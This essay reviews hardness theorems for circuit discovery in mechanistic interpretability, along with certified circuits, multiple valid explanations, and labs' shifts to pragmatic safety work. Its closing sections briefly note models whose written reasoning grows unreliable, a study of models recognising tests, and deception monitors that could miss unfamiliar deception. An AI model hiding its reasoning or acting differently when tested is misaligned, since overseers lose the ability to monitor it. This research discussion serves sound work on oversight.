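In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues wrote that, if their results held more generally, "there exist no such shortcuts 'in there'". The 2025 paper has more hardness results but concludes more encouragingly that intractability "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". The 2024 paper had already mentioned, near its end, that tractable methods would need extra knowledge about the structure of the problem or restrictions on the network. The 2025 paper, written for people who build such methods, develops this point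 into a research programme.

Adolfi and colleagues propose six lines of work. Researchers could look for more features that stay small in practice and make a query tractable, or invent new queries, as with quasi-minimality. They could accept a circuit whose output is only close to the network's. They could also frame queries in terms of units larger than neurons, such as parts of a network that act as a memory. Fifth, they could find out whether trained networks have some structure that makes the ideal queries easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but they want any such structure described so that algorithms can exploit it. Finally, researchers could compare network designs by how hard they are to interpret.

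### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan develop the second of these ideas in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network of six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

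| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting at least one particular component breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any components, singly or together, breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | v₁ |

"Locally" refers to single deletions, not to inputs. Adolfi and colleagues call the last two grades minimal and minimum. Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of the first grade, but deleting any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full network is a clearer example because it still works without v₆.

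Higher grades of minimality take more tests to reach. For n components, the halving search needs about log₂ n tests. A single pass that tries removing each component once, as ACDC does with connections, needs n. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but can need about n² tests. None of these methods is certain to reach subset-minimality, because adding a component to a working circuit can break it. In the five-neuron network, for example, the circuit made of x₁, b and the output neuron works on the input (1, 1), but adding x₂ breaks it.

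Hadad and colleagues found conditions under which this cannot happen. They require the circuit to work whatever values the deleted components take within a certain range, instead of setting those components to zero. If the range is suitable, adding components never stops the circuit from working, and a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. This partly answers a question Adolfi and colleagues had left open, whether a fast method can find a minimal circuit of any size. The answer is only partial because the method needs few tests but each one takes a lot of computation.

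The heavy computation comes from network verification, which uses software to prove that a network behaves within set limits for a continuous range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay close for all small changes to a few given images. This covers infinitely many inputs, but far from all possible ones.

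They compared this with ordinary pruning, which tests each deletion only on sampled images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 19.2% of the sampled circuits were robust to small changes in the images, against 100% of the certified ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46.5% and 100%. The 100% follows from the method, which deletes a component only when the verifier has proved it safe. The fragility of the sampled circuits is more informative, as is the small difference in size. Certified MNIST circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for sampled ones. Certified circuits took much longer to find, averaging 612 seconds instead of 0.3 on MNIST and 2,971 seconds instead of 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

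These were small vision models. The MNIST network had 31 neurons outside its input layer. In the largest of the four networks, the researchers kept or deleted whole filters, of which it had 72. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult for them.

For the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues also put a lower limit on the size of the smallest working circuit. They listed sets of up to three neurons that each share at least one neuron with every working circuit (small necessary circuits, in the 2025 paper's terms). A working circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest group of neurons that includes at least one from each set. In some runs the pruned circuit was exactly that size, which proved that it was a minimum circuit.

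## What do the results teach interpretability as a science, and how far do they reach?

Adolfi and colleagues ended the 2024 paper with lessons that apply well beyond circuits. They argued that being able to observe and alter everything in a network does not make questions about it efficient to answer, and that researchers may be overrating this access or letting it distract them.

The theorems support the claim about efficiency if the conjectures behind them hold. The proofs assume a researcher who knows every weight and bias, so missing information can't be what makes the queries hard. Access to the weights and biases still makes each experiment far easier to run, even when a question needs a great many experiments.

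Suppose an experiment takes an hour on a brain and a millisecond on a network. If a question needs one experiment per connection, studying 32,000 connections takes more than three and a half years of continuous work on the brain, but 32 seconds on the network. If the number of experiments doubles with each extra neuron, the same speed-up lets the researcher handle only about 22 more neurons. Access therefore helps most with questions that were already fairly easy. Most of Grace Lindsay's examples are of this kind, such as silencing a chosen group of neurons to see whether learning slows.

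Adolfi and colleagues also suggested that theories inside networks, if there are any, "could be just as hard to discover as those out here". They pointed to similar hardness results for experiments on brains and for top-down theorising, and to van Rooij and colleagues' disputed argument that learning human-like cognition is intractable. Every approach therefore seems to be computationally hard. But two NP-hard problems can differ greatly in practice, as Clique and Vertex Cover do, so these results don't show that the approaches are equally hard.

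One argument is that if researchers can't reliably separate the relevant circuit from the rest of a network, they can hardly expect to extract a theory quickly. This holds only if extracting a theory requires finding the kind of circuit studied in the proofs.

### The case for looking inside

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a route that doesn't. (Adolfi's 2024 paper had cited an earlier article of theirs as an example of the folklore.) Their main case is a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal Distill. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and traced the connections leading to those that seemed to detect curves. To check that these neurons weren't just recognising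 particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One researcher then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the explanation is short: simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. Nobody had to show that the circuit was the smallest possible or that it matched the network on every input. The example is good evidence that people can extract an understandable mechanism from a trained network, but it covers only one mechanism in the early layers of one vision model. Kästner and Crook also accept that such work takes a lot of money, time and skilled labour.

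They respond to the worry about complexity by noting that many curve detectors are rotated versions of one another, so explaining one largely explains the rest, and researchers needn't examine every parameter. They also list complete access among their reasons for being more optimistic about networks than about brains, which is the most explicit statement of the folklore. But they call only for "cautious optimism", and another of their reasons is that engineers can design networks to be easier to study. This is close to Adolfi and colleagues' view that tractable methods will need restricted networks or known structure.

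Kästner and Crook start their argument about safety from the fact that nobody can test a system on every input. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, but researchers could explain it once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Looking inside the model was useful here, but it doesn't solve the general problem of testing every input. Researchers face that problem again if they want a guarantee that a circuit matches the network everywhere, as the global query shows. The CLIP researchers learned something useful by asking what individual neurons respond to, which is a much easier question.

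### Are trained networks easier?

The theorems concern worst cases, so a method could fail on networks built to encode difficult graphs and still work on the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues replied to this objection in 2025 that too little is known about interpretability problems to assume anything more favourable, so worst-case analysis is the right way to find out which queries are solvable without further assumptions. They added that existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits in experiments, which suggests that the worst case is a fair guide to real difficulty.

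The first reply is a good reason to start with worst cases. The second is weaker, because a poor method will return bad circuits even when the problem is easy. A hardness proof for one class of networks also applies to any broader class that includes it, but trained MLPs are a narrower class than MLPs in general, so the proofs don't automatically apply to them. The theorems do establish that any fast method that reliably finds the smallest circuits in trained networks must depend on a property that not all MLPs have. The repetition that Kästner and Crook describe is a candidate, although repetition alone doesn't guarantee an easy search.

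### Neurons or features?

Another objection is that the proofs treat each neuron as a unit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a neuron in a language model typically contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. Many researchers therefore use methods such as dictionary learning to describe the model in terms of features instead of neurons. Each feature ideally has a single meaning and may be spread over many neurons.

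Adolfi and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that transformers contain MLPs, so the results bear on any search for circuits of neurons inside a transformer. They also cite advice that single neurons reflect a network's computations better than whole blocks do. That advice is a reason to study neurons rather than larger blocks, but it doesn't address the case for studying features.

Still, switching to features doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. If a single neuron can count as a feature, the networks in the proofs are a special case, so finding the fewest sufficient features is at least as hard as finding the fewest sufficient neurons. Turner and colleagues describe another obstacle in transformers, whose features interact through a channel with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. This can produce large weights between features that never occur together, and a researcher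 reading the weights may mistake these for part of the mechanism.

Neurons may also be more informative than many researchers thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations increased a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. In the Clique network used in the proofs, by contrast, all neurons are active when the input is 1. But sparse activity alone may not make the smallest circuit easy to find, because deleting an active neuron can switch on an inactive one. For example, deleting x₂ activates b in the five-neuron network on input (1, 1).

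### Exact answers

Practitioners rarely need the smallest circuit or one that matches the model exactly. The pruning algorithm ACDC allows small changes in a model's predictions, and its users want a circuit small enough to study.

The theorems already cover much of the question of circuit size, because the researcher chooses the size limit u. They don't rule out a method that returns a circuit several times larger than necessary. Such a circuit could still be very useful in a network with millions of neurons.

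A bigger gap is that the proofs don't cover circuits whose outputs may differ slightly from the network's. The 2025 paper leaves this case to future work, commenting that continuous outputs do not necessarily make a query easier. Allowing a circuit to be wrong on a small share of inputs clearly doesn't help in the worst case. The Clique network has only two possible inputs, so a circuit that must match it on at least 90% of inputs has to match it on both. But ACDC allows small differences in the output values, which is a different relaxation, and I think this is where the theorems are furthest from current practice.

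### Many circuits for one network

Adolfi and colleagues complained in 2024 that interpretability relies on "poorly understood heuristics to solve poorly understood computational problems". They cited a 2019 benchmark in which many popular methods for estimating the importance of input features did no better than choosing at random. Later work on circuits gives more direct evidence.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained an MLP with nine neurons to compute XOR and tried every possible circuit, selecting connections as well as neurons. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and 45,543 consistent ways to read the neurons in those circuits as logic gates, or about 536 per circuit. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for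 parts of the network that behaved like the steps of each, they again found more than one explanation. There were 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

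Computational hardness can't explain the XOR result, because the network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the hardness theorems may mean that evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, but these are separate problems, since a question with only one answer can still be hard to solve. If a network has many sufficient circuits, finding one reveals less about how the network works.

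Choosing the smallest circuit would leave fewer candidates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an explanation. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. On that view, finding the minimum circuit matters less, and so does the proof that it is hard to find.

*Certified Circuits* addresses the narrower problem that a circuit can change when researchers swap a few of the examples used to find it. Its method runs an existing discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components the algorithm selects almost every time. In the main tests on images, the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision to keep a component. On the GPT-2 Small task about years,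 the stable circuit needed 1% of the connections and the ordinary method's circuit needed 4%, and both circuits performed the task perfectly.

The results on images are harder to interpret. Circuits for individual classes, such as crocodiles, recognised 94% of a set of unusually difficult photographs, while the whole network recognised 7%. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the network on most of those photographs, so they were not sufficient in Adolfi's sense. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. A guarantee of stability is useful, but an algorithm that chose the same wrong neurons every time would also be stable.

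### Problems before methods

These disputes are partly about what a circuit is supposed to achieve, and Adolfi thinks research should begin with that question. In his computational meta-theory, researchers analyze a problem before choosing methods to solve it. His article with Laura van de Braak is about an earlier stage, how scientists find their problems.

In 2024, he, Vilas, David Poeppel and Gemma Roig also proposed a framework for inner interpretability based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience. According to Méloux and colleagues, the framework calls for explanations at several levels and for testing each explanation against several criteria. Applying it might eliminate some of the rival accounts of the XOR network, but wouldn't necessarily leave only one.

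Adolfi's talks in 2025 and 2026 call for joining theory and experiment, and the 2025 paper shows how this could work. Experimenters can tell theorists which features of real networks tend to stay small, and can check whether the features theorists propose stay small in practice. Researchers need this exchange because a formal query can fail to capture what they meant. For example, the output neuron by itself satisfies the 2025 paper's definition of a necessary circuit.

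### Safety after training

In their 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues warned against treating interpretability as a shortcut to safe systems. They argued that putting off safety problems until after training would not make them easier to solve, and suggested tackling some of them directly, such as by choosing training data more carefully. The theorems give this argument only limited support, because they don't measure how hard it is to make a system safe during training, and many safety checks don't require finding a smallest circuit.

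Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly about urgency. Researchers need to investigate cases of model misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. They also worry that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

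These reasons are not Adolfi's, and in one respect they support the opposite conclusion, because they make inspecting trained models more important. Adolfi and Lindsey do both find some interpretability goals hard. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. But Lindsey's report draws on experience, not complexity theory, and a complete account of a model is a different goal from the smallest circuit for one behaviour.

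Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues announced the move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Conmy had also led the work on ACDC. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda illustrated what simple methods can do with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

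Both teams have in effect chosen easier questions, as the 2025 paper recommends. For instance, checking which parts of a model respond to labelled examples of deception resembles the search for gnostic neurons, one of the few easy queries. But the result holds only for those examples, so a monitor built this way could miss deception that looks different inside the model. Lindsey says his team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
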